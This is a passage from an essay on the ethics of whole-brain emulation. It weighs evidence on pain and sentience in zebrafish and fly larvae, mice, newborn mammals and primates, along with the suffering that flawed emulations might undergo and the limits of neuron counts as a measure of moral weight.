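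Choosing between two places is harder to explain as a reflex. Curtright, Rosser and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Nociception in Zebrafish*, put five-day-old larvae alone in small oval pools, each lying across two metal plates. One plate kept half of the pool at 28.5°C, the temperature at which the larvae had grown up, and the other plate heated or cooled the other half. Each test lasted four minutes, and each experiment used 30 to 90 larvae. Larvae avoided the warmer half when it was hotter than about 30.5°C, and also avoided water that was too cold.

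The team then added a little mustard oil, an irritant that makes human skin more sensitive to heat. The larvae avoided 31.5°C more strongly and now preferred 24.5°C to the temperature they had grown up in. After the experimenters washed the oil away, this preference faded within half an hour, and the old one had returned by an hour. Without mustard oil, the opioid painkiller buprenorphine stopped the larvae from avoiding either 31.5°C or 24.5°C. With mustard oil, it removed their new preference for cooler water but only reduced their heat avoidance to the level of untreated larvae. Buprenorphine did not slow their swimming at 28.5°C, so it had probably not just sedated them. Naloxone blocked its effect on heat avoidance.

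Curtright and colleagues think the choice probably involves the brain, whereas the spinal cord might manage a simple escape movement. But a larva can choose a temperature without any rich comparison of the two halves of the pool. It swims faster where the water is too hot, and this alone would tend to carry it out of the heat, as with the woodlice.

A later zebrafish study, *A novel small molecule, AS1, reverses the negative hedonic valence*, reports a compound that made normally unpleasant stimuli attractive to the fish. The drug appears to change how the fish evaluate a stimulus, since a painkiller that only blocked the signals would have left them indifferent. Heat and the drug together activated brain regions linked to dopamine more than either did alone. This is evidence that young zebrafish have something like a system for marking stimuli as good or bad. It remains open whether larvae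 feel stimuli as good or bad, or whether the system only makes them approach some stimuli and avoid others.

### How much of the brain is involved

Lopez-Luna and colleagues say that no one can decide whether five-day-old larvae deserve protection until there is evidence on how their brains process harmful stimuli and whether they learn to avoid them.

*Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* reviews experiments in which oxytocin-releasing neurons in the hypothalamus responded to harmful stimuli and drove large tail bends, through a route separate from the fast escape reflex. According to *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit*, an irritant activated some of these neurons less and caused fewer large bends when larvae eight to ten days old had first received water that had held their close relatives. So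 the larva's response depends on its circumstances, and its brain does more than relay a signal from skin to tail, but five neurons can give a worm the same kind of flexibility.

Learning is the more important gap, because learning to avoid a place associated with harm is the one criterion that Irvine accepted as stated. Zanichelli and colleagues report that zebrafish larvae can do this, but "larva" covers the first 30 days of life, and the same researchers describe memory at five or six days as limited. Larvae begin to get used to repeated stimuli at five days. *Loss of the Habenula Intrinsic Neuromodulator Kisspeptin1 Affects Learning in Larval Zebrafish* (Lupton, Sengupta and colleagues, 2017) summarises older accounts of the mechanism, in which neurons in a small region called the ventral habenula fire more as a fish comes to expect punishment, and less once it has learned to avoid it.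 Finding this pattern at five days would be better evidence than any change in swimming speed. Researchers may soon be able to look for it across the whole brain, because *CaMPARI2 enables stimulus-locked whole-brain activity mapping at cellular resolution* describes a way to capture activity in freely swimming larvae.

### The European rule

Directive 2010/63/EU, the European Union's law on animal experiments, protects vertebrates, including larvae that can feed independently. A zebrafish lives on its yolk at first and starts to hunt at around five days. Laboratories usually date independent feeding from 120 hours after fertilisation, although Lopez-Luna and colleagues date it from six days in one of their papers. The directive also covers younger animals if researchers intend to let them live past that stage and expect the procedure to make them suffer once they reach it.

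Feeding is a convenient marker of development, but it is only indirect evidence of sentience. It has some relevance under Merker's theory, because a larva that chases prey must locate it, turn towards it and control its whole body. But the larva already has a midbrain before its yolk runs out. Birch, who classes larval fish as investigation priorities, says that the five-day rule "may well be an error", since larvae of about that age already show many of the pain-related behaviours of adults.

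The line falls in the middle of the period that matters for emulation, because researchers usually record zebrafish brains between days five and seven. One of the whole brains they have imaged in enough detail to trace its wiring also came from a five-day-old fish. A laboratory needs authorisation under the directive to record on day seven, but may not need it on day five. The directive covers only live animals, so it would not apply to the resulting emulation.

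The rule also gives researchers a reason to use younger fish. Lopez-Luna and colleagues recommend replacing adults with five-day-old larvae in pain research because the law does not protect larvae that young, and they killed their unused larvae before the sixth day. This is relative replacement within a single species. Larvae can stand in for adults only if they respond as adults do, but the more similar their responses are, the less reason there is to think that larvae suffer less. Lopez-Luna and colleagues recognise that their results raise the question of whether to protect larvae.

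### Probabilities for the adult and the larva

The calculation used for the fly also works for fish. As before, let m be the probability that something like a midbrain is enough for sentience. If it is enough, adult fish are very likely to be sentient, say 95 percent, since they have the structures themselves and not just an insect's version of them. If it is not, their pallium might still do some of what a cortex does, which could justify 25 percent. Then

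p(adult fish) = 0.95m + 0.25(1 − m).

With m at 0.1, the probability is 32 percent, and with m at 0.6 it is 67 percent.

For a larva of five to seven days, both conditional figures should be lower. Birch notes that nobody knows when the relevant midbrain mechanisms start to work, and a larva has about one percent of an adult's neurons, most of its forebrain being still to come. Using 60 percent and 5 percent gives

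p(larva) = 0.6m + 0.05(1 − m),

or about 11 percent with m at 0.1 and 38 percent with m at 0.6.

These inputs are judgements, like those for the fly. Someone who gives more weight to the trout and goldfish experiments would choose a higher number for adults, and doubts that a five-day-old midbrain does much would justify a lower one for larvae. Ranges of 30 to 90 percent for the adult zebrafish and 5 to 50 percent for the larva seem defensible.

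The larva's range for the probability of sentience is almost the same as the fly's, which is 10 to 50 percent. Moving from an insect to a week-old vertebrate therefore need not make sentience more likely. Uncertainty about sentience makes running a larval emulation 2 to 20 times less bad in expectation than running a mouse emulation, but it makes running an adult zebrafish emulation at most about 3 times less bad.

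## Mice and primates

Biologists who disagree about whether fish are sentient mostly agree that mice are. A mouse has both the layered cortex that Key thinks pain requires and the midbrain structures that Merker thinks are enough for basic experience, so it meets both criteria. Birch says he has met very few people who can keep doubting that all mammals are sentient.

Some theories allow for a difference in sentience between mice and primates. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the animal represents itself as being in that state. Birch cites a version, defended by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, that links consciousness to the granular prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain with a distinct layer of small, densely packed cells. Primates have this region, but most anatomists think rodents do not. If this version is right, a mouse might behave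 exactly as if it were in pain and feel nothing, while a monkey could suffer a great deal.

If this theory were true, the ascending order would work very well, because none of the animals emulated before the primates could suffer. But few people believe the theory. Someone who gives it a 5 percent chance, and has no other doubts that mice are sentient, would put the probability that they are at 95 percent.

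### Evidence that pain is unpleasant for mice

Mice in pain make a recognisable face. The mouse grimace scale, introduced in 2010, scores five features from 0 to 2: narrowed eyes, a bulging nose, bulging cheeks, and the positions of the ears and whiskers. Its developers photographed mice before and after an injection of dilute acetic acid. People who did not know which photographs were which correctly judged whether the mouse was in pain 72 percent of the time, and over 97 percent of the time when the pictures came from high-definition video. Morphine reduced the grimace in mice with an inflamed bladder. Nerve injuries, which probably cause pain for weeks, did not produce the grimace.

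A grimace could be a reflex, as Irvine would point out. To test this, the developers destroyed part of the insula, a brain region that is active in people when pain has a strong emotional component. The mice then grimaced less after the acid, but their abdomens contracted as often as before. People with damage to the insula sometimes feel pain without being distressed by it, so the mouse's face may reflect how unpleasant the pain is. But only four mice had the intended damage, and destroying two other regions linked to the unpleasantness of pain did not change the grimace. The scale is still in use. *Evaluation of Spontaneous Pain in a Monosodium Iodoacetate-Induced Mouse Model of Osteoarthritis* scored the faces of mice both by eye and with software.

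Injured mice will also work for a painkiller. Cabañero, Ramírez-López and colleagues (2020), in *Protective role of neuronal and lymphoid cannabinoid CB2 receptors in neuropathic pain*, taught mice to poke a sensor with their noses to get food. They then partly tied off the sciatic nerve in some of the mice and gave the others a sham operation. Afterwards, each successful poke delivered a non-opioid painkiller into a vein. At the higher of two doses, the injured mice poked more than the sham-operated ones, which poked no more for the drug than for an inactive liquid. The drug also made the injured mice less anxious in a raised maze. Injured mice that lacked the receptor for the drug took less of it.

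The zebrafish that moved to water containing lidocaine may have stopped swimming just because the irritation stopped, but that can't explain why a mouse performs a learned action to get relief. Lax, George and colleagues (2014), in *The mGluR5 Antagonist Fenobam Induces Analgesic Conditioned Place Preference in Mice*, found a similar pattern when they gave mice a painkiller in one chamber and an inactive liquid in another. Mice with a nerve injury came to prefer the painkiller's chamber, and sham-operated mice did not. Morphine attracted both groups, so a drug that healthy mice ignore makes a better test.

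One result with opioids is hard to reconcile with the others. In *Effect of Chronic Pain on Fentanyl Self-Administration in Mice*, uninjured mice pressed a lever that delivered fentanyl more than an inactive one, while mice with a nerve injury pressed both about equally. If the injured mice were in pain, they had an extra reason to want the drug. Perhaps the injury made fentanyl less rewarding, or the dose did not relieve this kind of pain.

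The most direct evidence comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in how unpleasant pain is for people. *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2025) describes neurons there whose activity tracks pain-related behaviour in mice. A nerve injury persistently changed this activity, and morphine reversed the change. Morphine also reduced the behaviour the researchers took as a sign of distress, but the mice still detected stimuli and had normal reflexes. People on morphine similarly report that they still notice pain but mind it less. The team then used gene therapy to add an off switch to the cingulate neurons that respond to opioids. Switching these neurons off relieved pain much as morphine does, and Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy ‘switch’ may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) reports that it did not affect normal sensation.

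Experiments on rats separate the sensory and emotional sides of pain even more clearly. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* reviews work in which researchers blocked opioid receptors in the front of the cingulate cortex and then gave injured rats a non-opioid painkiller. The drug still made the rats less sensitive to touch, but they no longer preferred the place where they had received it. Destroying the neurons that carry these receptors had the same effect. Those rats still learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so they had not lost the ability to learn or to enjoy a reward.

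Not every circuit separates the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) found prefrontal neurons in male mice that affect both, in *A molecularly defined basalo-prefrontal-thalamic circuit regulates sensory and affective dimensions of pain*. Still, rodents seem to process the unpleasantness of pain partly in the same region as people do, and experimenters can remove the unpleasantness while leaving detection intact. A defender of Rolls's theory can reply that the unpleasantness stays unconscious in a mouse. None of these experiments rules that out, but it would mean that mice don't suffer despite having most of the mechanisms that produce suffering in people.

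### What a faulty mouse emulation might undergo

These experiments were on mice with working brains. The early runs of a mouse emulation would be of brains that do not work properly, and there is much less evidence about those. We know fairly well what existing models get wrong, but we can only guess what such errors would feel like. The models' parameters are uncertain, and many models lack a body and most of the brain's chemical signals.

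If a modeller makes inhibition in the cortex too weak, the emulation could have something like a seizure, with activity spreading until a very large number of neurons fire together. This can happen in any densely connected network, and it is easy to notice because firing rates become abnormal. But people usually lose consciousness when a seizure involves both halves of the brain, whereas a seizure confined to one region can cause intense fear. A mildly unbalanced emulation might therefore suffer more than a severely unbalanced one, and its operators would be less likely to notice and stop it.

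An emulation might also lack senses. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the mouse cortex model on Fugaku as simulating a resting state. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk by Sandberg, argues that an emulated brain could not function properly without a virtual body and environment. But a brain without input may still feel something. People who have lost a limb often feel pain where it used to be, so pain does not require signals from the part that hurts. A model of the cortex alone is less worrying if Merker is right, because it lacks the midbrain.

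If the emulation has a body but cannot control it, its suffering would be hard to detect. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed that she was unconscious. She later described through a keyboard how frightening it had been to have her airway suctioned, and said she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. No one had told her about her feeding tube, and she had wondered why she did not eat.

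A mouse emulation in a similar condition could not grimace or poke a sensor for a painkiller. Researchers could check its cingulate neurons for the pattern that accompanies pain in living mice. But that pattern might mean something different in a badly fitted model, or the model might suffer without producing it.

Finally, damage to an emulation could last. If its synapses change with experience, a bad period might alter them, as a nerve injury alters a living mouse's cingulate cortex. Every run started from a state saved afterward would include the change, though restoring an earlier backup would undo it. A model with fixed synapses could not acquire damage this way, but it could have the damage from the start if it were poorly fitted.

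Some of the harm might be deliberate, and better models would not prevent it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that clinicians hope to use emulations to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders. To test an anxiety treatment on an emulated mouse, a researcher would need the mouse to be anxious. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Carl Shulman, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects experiments that mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes to leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill.

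### Emulations that no one can repair or switch off

Sandberg worries about what to do with failed emulations. He told Live Science that flawed early scans could produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". It might be wrong to switch them off, and it is unclear whether researchers could store them and try to make a better version. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his 2014 paper, which argues that if it is wrong to end the life of a human patient in a certain condition, it is also wrong to end the emulation of one. Researchers could then have many emulated "patients" that use up resources, teach them nothing and have no realistic chance of a cure. In the talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg added that some emulations might have lives not worth experiencing and be unable to say so.

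Sandberg raised this problem about human emulations, but it is much less serious for mice. Laboratories routinely kill mice when an experiment ends or when the animals are suffering too much. By Sandberg's principle of analogy, researchers could treat emulated mice the same way. Pausing a mouse emulation also stops its simulated time, so storing it adds nothing to expected suffering. The danger is that researchers keep running a damaged emulation, either out of a sense of duty or because nobody has noticed the damage.

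Sandberg also suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. The cingulate experiments suggest a way to make a virtual painkiller, since researchers could inhibit the same neurons in the model. But they would need to know that the model's cingulate cortex worked like a mouse's, which they could not assume in the early runs. A project that needs to reproduce a whole mouse could leave out the pain system at first, but would eventually have to add it.

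### Whether to emulate monkeys before humans

The argument for a primate stage is that, of the animals laboratories commonly use, monkeys have the brains most like ours. A method that works on mice may fail on the granular prefrontal cortex, which mice may lack, or on the long connections of a much larger brain. Emulating a monkey first would expose these errors, and fixing them then could spare a person from them.

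Other errors would not show in a monkey emulation, such as garbled language or garbled memories of a person's life, so a human emulation could still go badly wrong after the monkey emulation had passed every test. Success with monkeys might also lead to a human stage, just as success with flies might lead to a mouse stage.

The welfare objection to emulating monkeys is that they can suffer, which hardly anyone doubts. Rolls's theory might justify the mouse stage, but it doesn't justify this one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emulating a human without any monkey work would take 100 runs, that monkey work would make half of them unnecessary, and that a monkey run is half as bad as a human run. By the break-even condition, the monkey stage then reduces expected suffering only if it takes fewer than 100 runs, compared with a limit of 300,000 in the earlier example with flies and mice.

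A monkey also cannot consent to being emulated or describe what it is like, as a human volunteer can. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers may not learn whether software suffers until they can ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious or is in pain. On this view, going straight from mice to a human volunteer would involve fewer beings that cannot speak for themselves and would produce better evidence.

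But the volunteer is not the person who will live as the emulation. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that an emulation cannot accept or refuse its own creation. It also depends on whoever controls the hardware for its survival, as a small child depends on adults, and this may last for its whole existence. An accurate emulation would probably remember volunteering and still endorse the decision, but a badly damaged one might not remember it, or might bitterly regret it.

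Damage weakens the argument from reporting too. The emulations most in need of help may be unable to ask for it, as Bainbridge was. So a volunteer's advantages over a monkey are smallest in the early attempts, when the failures are likely to be worst, and grow as the method improves. Researchers also might not be allowed to switch off a failed human emulation. Scanning will probably destroy the brain of either a monkey or a volunteer, though only the volunteer would have chosen it. Live Science compares the human procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

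Chomanski thinks that the ethics of creating vulnerable emulations depends mainly on whether institutions can stop people from exploiting them. Such protection matters even more for emulated monkeys because, unlike emulated people, they couldn't complain.

### Marmosets and macaques in current plans

Few emulation projects currently seem to be planning a non-human primate stage. Eon goes straight from the mouse to the human, as do Zanichelli and colleagues, skipping marmosets and macaques.

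Japan is the main exception, though a partial one. Its Brain/MINDS programme, which ran from 2014 to 2024, chose the marmoset partly because its nearly smooth brain is easier to image and record from electrically, and because researchers can modify its genes. Brain/MINDS (2026) describes a new version of the programme's marmoset atlas, which combines the cortical regions of ten stained brains into a common map. This kind of atlas shows where regions lie but does not trace the wiring between individual neurons.

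The six-year programme that followed centres on a "digital brain". According to the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's page *Digital Brain Project*, it will combine data on the structure and activity of several species' brains to help researchers understand brain function and treat neuropsychiatric disorders. The studies that joined the project in 2025 include a simulation of the human brain and body and a method for translating brain images between species. Marmosets could therefore contribute much data to a human model without anyone emulating a marmoset first. This would avoid the suffering of emulated monkeys, but not of the living monkeys that supply the data. It would also mean that the first primate emulation to go wrong might be a human one.

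## Emulating larvae and newborns before adults

The ascending order ranks species, but researchers can also start with younger animals within a species. They already do this with zebrafish, because only the larva is transparent enough to record. They could also emulate fly larvae before adult flies and newborn mice before adult mice. Immature brains have fewer connections, so they should be easier to emulate. If young animals feel less than adults, failed attempts would also do less harm. Fly larvae are probably less likely to suffer than adult flies. The evidence for mice is mixed, and newborns may be more sensitive than adults.

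### Maps of immature brains

The first complete wiring map of an insect brain came from a fruit fly larva. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. An adult fly's brain has roughly 46 times as many neurons and 90 times as many synapses. The team chose a larva in its first instar, the stage between hatching and the first moult, because its brain was small enough to image and trace in a reasonable time. Even at this age, a larva forms short- and long-term memories and chooses between actions.

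The map is also useful for testing modelling assumptions. About a third of the synapses do not follow the textbook pattern, in which one neuron's output branch contacts another's input branch. Some connect two output branches, for example. Shiu's model of the adult fly ignores such differences because it treats each neuron as a single unit. The map has only 3,000 neurons, so testing whether these differences matter would take little computing power.

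How much modellers can learn about an adult brain from a young one depends on how the brain grows. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms at ages from newly hatched to adult. The number of synapses rose from about 1,300 to 8,000, but the neurons' branches kept their shapes and relative positions. Most of the new synapses strengthened connections that existed at hatching. Connections among the interneurons changed little, while the sensory and motor pathways changed a lot. Modellers could therefore probably reuse much of a correct model of a young worm's interneurons for the adult.

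A fly larva's wiring is stable too, while it remains a larva. *Conserved neural circuit structure across Drosophila larval development revealed by comparative connectomics* (Gerhard, Andrade and colleagues, 2017) compared the circuits that process harmful stimuli in a first-instar and a third-instar larva. Between the two stages, the neurons grew fivefold and received five times as many synapses, but the share of input from particular partners stayed about the same. When the larva becomes a pupa, it rebuilds much of its brain. Many adult neurons develop from cells that are still undifferentiated in the larva, so a larval map cannot show how they will connect.

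### Whether fly larvae can suffer

Parasitic wasps attack more than 60 percent of fruit fly larvae in the wild, by one estimate. A larva under attack rolls sideways like a corkscrew. *Nociception in fruit fly larvae* (Boivin, Zhu and Ohyama, 2023) reviews experiments that produce the same response in the laboratory. A probe heated to 38–42°C makes larvae roll after a delay, and one heated to 42–52°C makes them roll at once. Acid also makes them roll, while an irritant found in mustard oil makes them writhe. They usually freeze and then back away if a stiff filament touches the head, crawl forward if it touches the tail, and roll if it touches the middle.

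Nociception could explain all of these escape movements. One class of sensory neuron detects most of the harmful stimuli, and silencing it weakens the responses. Further along the circuit, a single pair of neurons triggers rolling. Vibration makes rolling more likely, so the circuit also combines information from different senses.

The evidence for sentience is stronger in adult flies than in juveniles. Adults met six of the eight criteria that Gibbons and colleagues applied, and juveniles met three or four, though this exaggerates the difference because researchers have tested juveniles much less. Anatomy is a better reason to distinguish them. Birch notes that the central complex, on which Barron and Klein based their case for insect experience, is immature even in third-instar fruit fly larvae, the last stage before metamorphosis. He therefore classes insect larvae as investigation priorities,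 and thinks older larvae are more likely to be sentient than younger ones.

This justifies some discount for larvae, but probably not a very large one. Rethink Priorities' *If Adult Insects Matter, How Much Do Juveniles Matter?* considers the black soldier fly, whose brain grows from about 20,000 cells in the last larval stage to 330,000 in the adult. But 87 percent of the adult's brain cells are in the optic lobes, which process vision, and the remaining 43,000 or so are only about twice as many as in the whole larval brain. Rethink Priorities found no plausible argument that an adult insect matters 1,000 times as much as a juvenile. Fruit fly larvae also have to find food and defend themselves, and the report suggests that such larvae may need abilities that a honeybee grub, fed by adults, does not.

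The earlier calculation used a 70 percent chance that adult flies are sentient if something like a midbrain is enough, and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. For a larva, 25 and 2 percent seem reasonable, given its immature central complex. The larva's probability of sentience is then about 4 percent with m at 0.1, as before, and 16 percent with m at 0.6. Both figures are a little over a third of the adult's, so judged only by the probability of sentience, a larval run is about a third as bad in expectation as an adult run.

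### Newborn mammals

If pain requires a cortex, a young mammal cannot feel it until its cortex receives signals from the body. These signals reach the cortex through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. In human fetuses, fibres from the thalamus connect with the cortex at about 24 weeks of pregnancy. In 2010, a working group of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded that fetuses cannot feel pain before then.

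Stuart Derbyshire, a member of that group, later changed his mind. In 2020 he and John Bockmann argued that pain might be possible from about 12 weeks, when fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate, a temporary layer that forms before the mature cortex. Some of the evidence that the subplate already performs some of the cortex's functions came from a study of hearing in ferrets. Derbyshire and Bockmann also took seriously Merker's view that pain may not need a cortex. Birch uses their date to class human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester. He told 80,000 Hours that the midbrain mechanisms start working before the cortical ones.

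Mice are born with much less mature brains than human babies. Fibres from the thalamus reach the cortex shortly before birth and settle into roughly their adult pattern over the first week. Someone who agrees with Key might therefore consider a one-day-old mouse much safer to emulate than an adult, while someone who agrees with Merker would see less difference, because the midbrain develops earlier.

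Newborn rodents react to injury. Experiments on rat pups, many of them by Maria Fitzgerald and colleagues in London, show that pups pull a leg away from a weaker touch than adults do. Their movements are also larger, longer-lasting and less accurate. One reason is that the brain cannot yet suppress signals of harm in the spinal cord, as an adult's can through fibres running down from the brainstem. Stimulating this pathway does not suppress the signals until pups are about ten days old, and the effect takes roughly another ten days to mature. During the first three weeks, part of the brainstem mostly amplifies the signals instead. A faithful emulation of a newborn rodent would therefore lack one of the adult's defences against pain.

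However, a stronger reflex does not prove that the pup feels more. Some findings even suggest that pups are less affected than adults. Rats that suffer nerve damage in the first few weeks of life do not immediately develop the lasting sensitivity to touch that adults do, though it can appear when they are older. Pups younger than about ten days also learn to approach a smell that experimenters have paired with a mild electric shock, whereas older rats learn to avoid it. The shock may not be unpleasant to young pups, or it may be unpleasant but they cannot yet learn to avoid it, which would help them stay close to a mother who sometimes steps on them. In the second case, a test based on learned avoidance would miss real suffering.

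The evidence therefore does not support treating an emulation of a newborn mouse as less bad than an emulation of an adult. Someone confident that pain needs a mature cortex could still count emulations of the first few days of life as less bad, but others should allow for the possibility that newborns suffer more than adults.

### Surgery on newborn babies

Until the 1980s, surgeons commonly operated on newborn babies without adequate anaesthesia. Birch recounts the case of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who had chest surgery lasting hours after receiving a drug that paralysed him but left him conscious. The anaesthesiologist said she had never been shown that premature babies feel pain, and told Jeffrey's mother, Jill Lawson, that he had been too sick for powerful anaesthetics.

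Lawson campaigned publicly for change. Around the same time, K. J. S. Anand, then a doctoral student at Oxford, led a randomised trial comparing light and deep anaesthesia in newborns. Babies under light anaesthesia had stress responses three to five times greater than those of adults. In 1987 the main American associations of paediatricians and anaesthesiologists recommended anaesthesia and pain relief for newborns.

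Nobody had proved that the babies felt pain. Anand and his co-author Hickey wrote that they could not tell from their data whether babies experienced these responses subjectively. But the stress was dangerous, so even a doctor who doubted that newborns felt pain had a medical reason to prevent the stress. Birch agrees with the pain researcher Patrick McGrath that the public outcry was probably essential too.

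An emulated newborn would have neither protection, because a stress response in software does not endanger a patient and there are no parents to complain. Researchers might still suppress the stress response if it spoiled their results, but a project studying pain or stress would have a reason not to. Any precautions would therefore have to rest on the possibility that the emulation is sentient.

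### A brain that keeps changing

A young animal's brain is also a moving target. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, a rule f turns one state of the brain, x(t), into the next. If an adult's synapses are treated as fixed, the wiring can simply be part of f. In a developing brain the wiring, W, changes as well and needs a rule of its own, g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t), W(t))

W(t+1) = g(I, x(t), W(t))

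The rule g has to describe how neurons grow branches and how synapses form, strengthen and disappear. It must also add new neurons, so W gets larger during the run. A connectome gives W only at the moment the animal died, so a series of connectomes has to come from different individuals. This makes growth hard to separate from individual variation. Witvliet and colleagues found that about 43 percent of the connections in their adult worms were not shared by all of them, although these connections were mostly weak and made up only 16 percent of the synapses.

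Researchers have begun to study the problem in worms. Alicea's *Raising the Connectome* (2020) traces how cells in the embryo become a working network, and *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes* uses maps from different ages to model how the wiring changes. There is much less data on larger animals. Zanichelli and colleagues say that an embodied emulation must capture how the brain's structure and function change over time, but data on both from the same individual are exceptionally rare even at a single age.

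The alternative is to freeze the wiring. This barely reduces accuracy in a one-minute run, since a living larva's brain hardly changes in that time. In a run lasting weeks, an emulated newborn mouse would stay a newborn, while a real one would mature. If the missing inhibition from the brainstem makes pain worse, the emulation would never outgrow the problem. The dauer larva, a form that worms take when they are crowded or starving, may be a better subject for a long run with fixed wiring, because it can survive for months without feeding before it resumes development.

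Letting the emulation grow up would avoid keeping it a newborn permanently, but it would add a lot of simulated time. A mouse takes about eight weeks to mature, which is roughly 80,000 minutes. One run from birth to adulthood would add as much to N × T, the total simulated time, as 80,000 one-minute runs. A correct growth rule might make up for this by producing the adult's synapse strengths without a parameter sweep, but a wrong one could spoil the whole run, because early errors would affect everything that grew afterwards. Early suffering might also have lasting effects. Birch cites abundant evidence linking signs of pain and stress in newborn babies to later developmental problems, and a faithful emulation would presumably reproduce that link.

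### When a juvenile stage is worth its runs

The break-even condition applies to a juvenile stage as it does to a different species. Suppose emulating an adult mouse would take 1,000 runs, and work on newborns would make 10 percent of them unnecessary. If a newborn run causes as much suffering as an adult run, the newborn stage must take fewer than 100 runs to reduce the total. If it causes twice as much, the limit is 50. There are also reasons to expect little of the work on newborns to transfer to adults. For example, the chemical messenger GABA, which inhibits neurons in adult mice, can excite them in newborns, so a modeller would have to refit some of the most important settings. A newborn stage therefore looks hard to justify unless the project is about development itself.

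The worm is a better case because its core wiring lasts from hatching to adulthood. The fly larva is more useful for testing general methods than for predicting the adult's wiring. Modellers could use it to measure how well a connectome and simple neuron models predict recorded activity, and what they learn would still be useful despite the rewiring at metamorphosis.

If those general lessons are what helps with mice, the larva could replace the adult fly. In the earlier example, 100,000 adult fly runs produced a transfer of 0.3 to mice, for a total of 800 units of expected suffering. Suppose the same number of larval runs, each a third as bad, produces a transfer of 0.25. The larval stage then adds about 33 units and leaves 750 units of mouse suffering, for a total of 783. If the larva's transfer is only 0.2, the total is 833, and the adult fly is the better choice.

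Emulating a smaller or younger brain can also increase total suffering. If modellers learn less from each larval run than from each adult run, they may need many more larval runs. In the example with a transfer of 0.25, the larva loses its advantage over the adult fly once modellers need more than 150,000 larval runs. Birch similarly argues that killing farmed insect larvae earlier might increase total suffering because farmers would need more of them to produce the same amount of protein.

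## Neuron counts as a measure of the capacity to suffer

Uncertainty about sentience makes running a fly emulation only two to ten times less bad than running a mouse emulation, so a much larger difference would have to come mainly from how intensely each animal can suffer. The ascending order is based on the assumption that animals with more neurons can suffer more intensely. The evidence for this is weak, and even the order depends on what one counts.

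### Neurons, synapses and brain volume

A larval zebrafish has fewer neurons than an adult fly, so any measure of concern that rises with neuron count ranks the zebrafish, the first vertebrate in the sequence, below the fly that precedes it. Ranking them by brain volume reverses the order, because the larva's brain is twice as large as the fly's. Synapse counts can't settle the disagreement, because Zanichelli and colleagues report no total for the larva.

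The gap between fly and mouse also depends on the measure. The mouse has 500 times as many neurons, about 4,400 times as many synapses and about 11,000 times the brain volume. A cubic millimetre of fly brain holds about 3.5 million neurons, compared with about 160,000 in the mouse. But each mouse neuron has around 3,000 synapses, while each fly neuron has about 360.

Some of these neurons may not contribute to suffering. About 52 million of the mouse's 70 million are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Without them, the mouse has only about 130 times as many neurons as the fly. If the fly's optic lobes hold 87 percent of its neurons, as they do in the black soldier fly, leaving them out as well would raise the ratio to about 1,000.

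### Why more neurons might mean more suffering

*What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* (Shriver, 2022), a report for Rethink Priorities, examines the case for using neuron counts as a multiplier when comparing the welfare of different species. Supporters of this approach mostly treat the count as a rough proxy, much as economists use consumption to approximate human well-being. Researchers can measure it as a definite number, and it roughly matches common intuitions, ranking humans highest, followed by chimpanzees, dogs, chickens and fruit flies. Using it is also almost certainly better than giving animals no weight, which is what most economic analysis does.

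Shriver found few explicit arguments that extra neurons make pain worse. The most promising is that a larger brain can process more information and so have more possible states, including more degrees of pain. But the philosopher Henry Shevlin points out that the extra degrees could either allow more intense pain or divide the same range more finely. A thermometer marked in tenths of a degree doesn't necessarily go any higher than one marked in whole degrees. Nobody knows which happened as brains grew.

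Another argument is that pain requires a minimum number of neurons, because to feel it an animal probably has to represent its body, register how strong a stimulus is and connect this to behaviour. The worm may fall below that minimum. However, this gives no reason to think that pain keeps getting worse as neurons are added above the minimum, and if pain depends on certain abilities, researchers can look for those directly instead of counting neurons.

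### Shriver's case against relying on the count

A brain's processing power depends on much more than its number of neurons. Other factors Shriver lists are how fast neurons fire, how many connections they have, how far signals travel and how much energy the tissue uses. Small brains tend to use more energy for their size, so they can sustain more computation in a given volume. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, but few people would conclude that an elephant's pain is three times as bad as a human's.

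Studies of people don't show a simple relationship between pain and the amount of brain tissue either. Some find that people who are more sensitive to heat have a thicker cortex in regions that process pain, but chronic pain more often goes with a loss of volume in such regions. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained software to recognise acute physical pain from a brain scan with over 90 percent accuracy, using a pattern in which some areas became more active and others less. We also can't tell from brain scans which of two people is in more pain, because pain rated eight out of ten looks different in different brains.

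Human studies are weaker evidence about flies and mice than they seem, because they could easily miss an effect of neuron count that matters a great deal across species. In a discussion of the essay *Might intense agony be widespread*, Vasco Grilo notes that estimates of the number of neurons in humans range from 61 to 99 billion, less than a factor of two, whereas humans have about a million times as many neurons as shrimp.

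Shriver's thought experiment is more persuasive. It replaces one direct connection in a network of eight neurons with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5 percent more neurons but produces the same outputs from the same inputs. It would be strange if this made its experiences 62.5 percent more intense. A defender of neuron counts can reply that evolution and development remove most redundant neurons, so extra neurons in real animals usually do something. That seems right, but it makes the count at best a sign of whatever determines the capacity to suffer.

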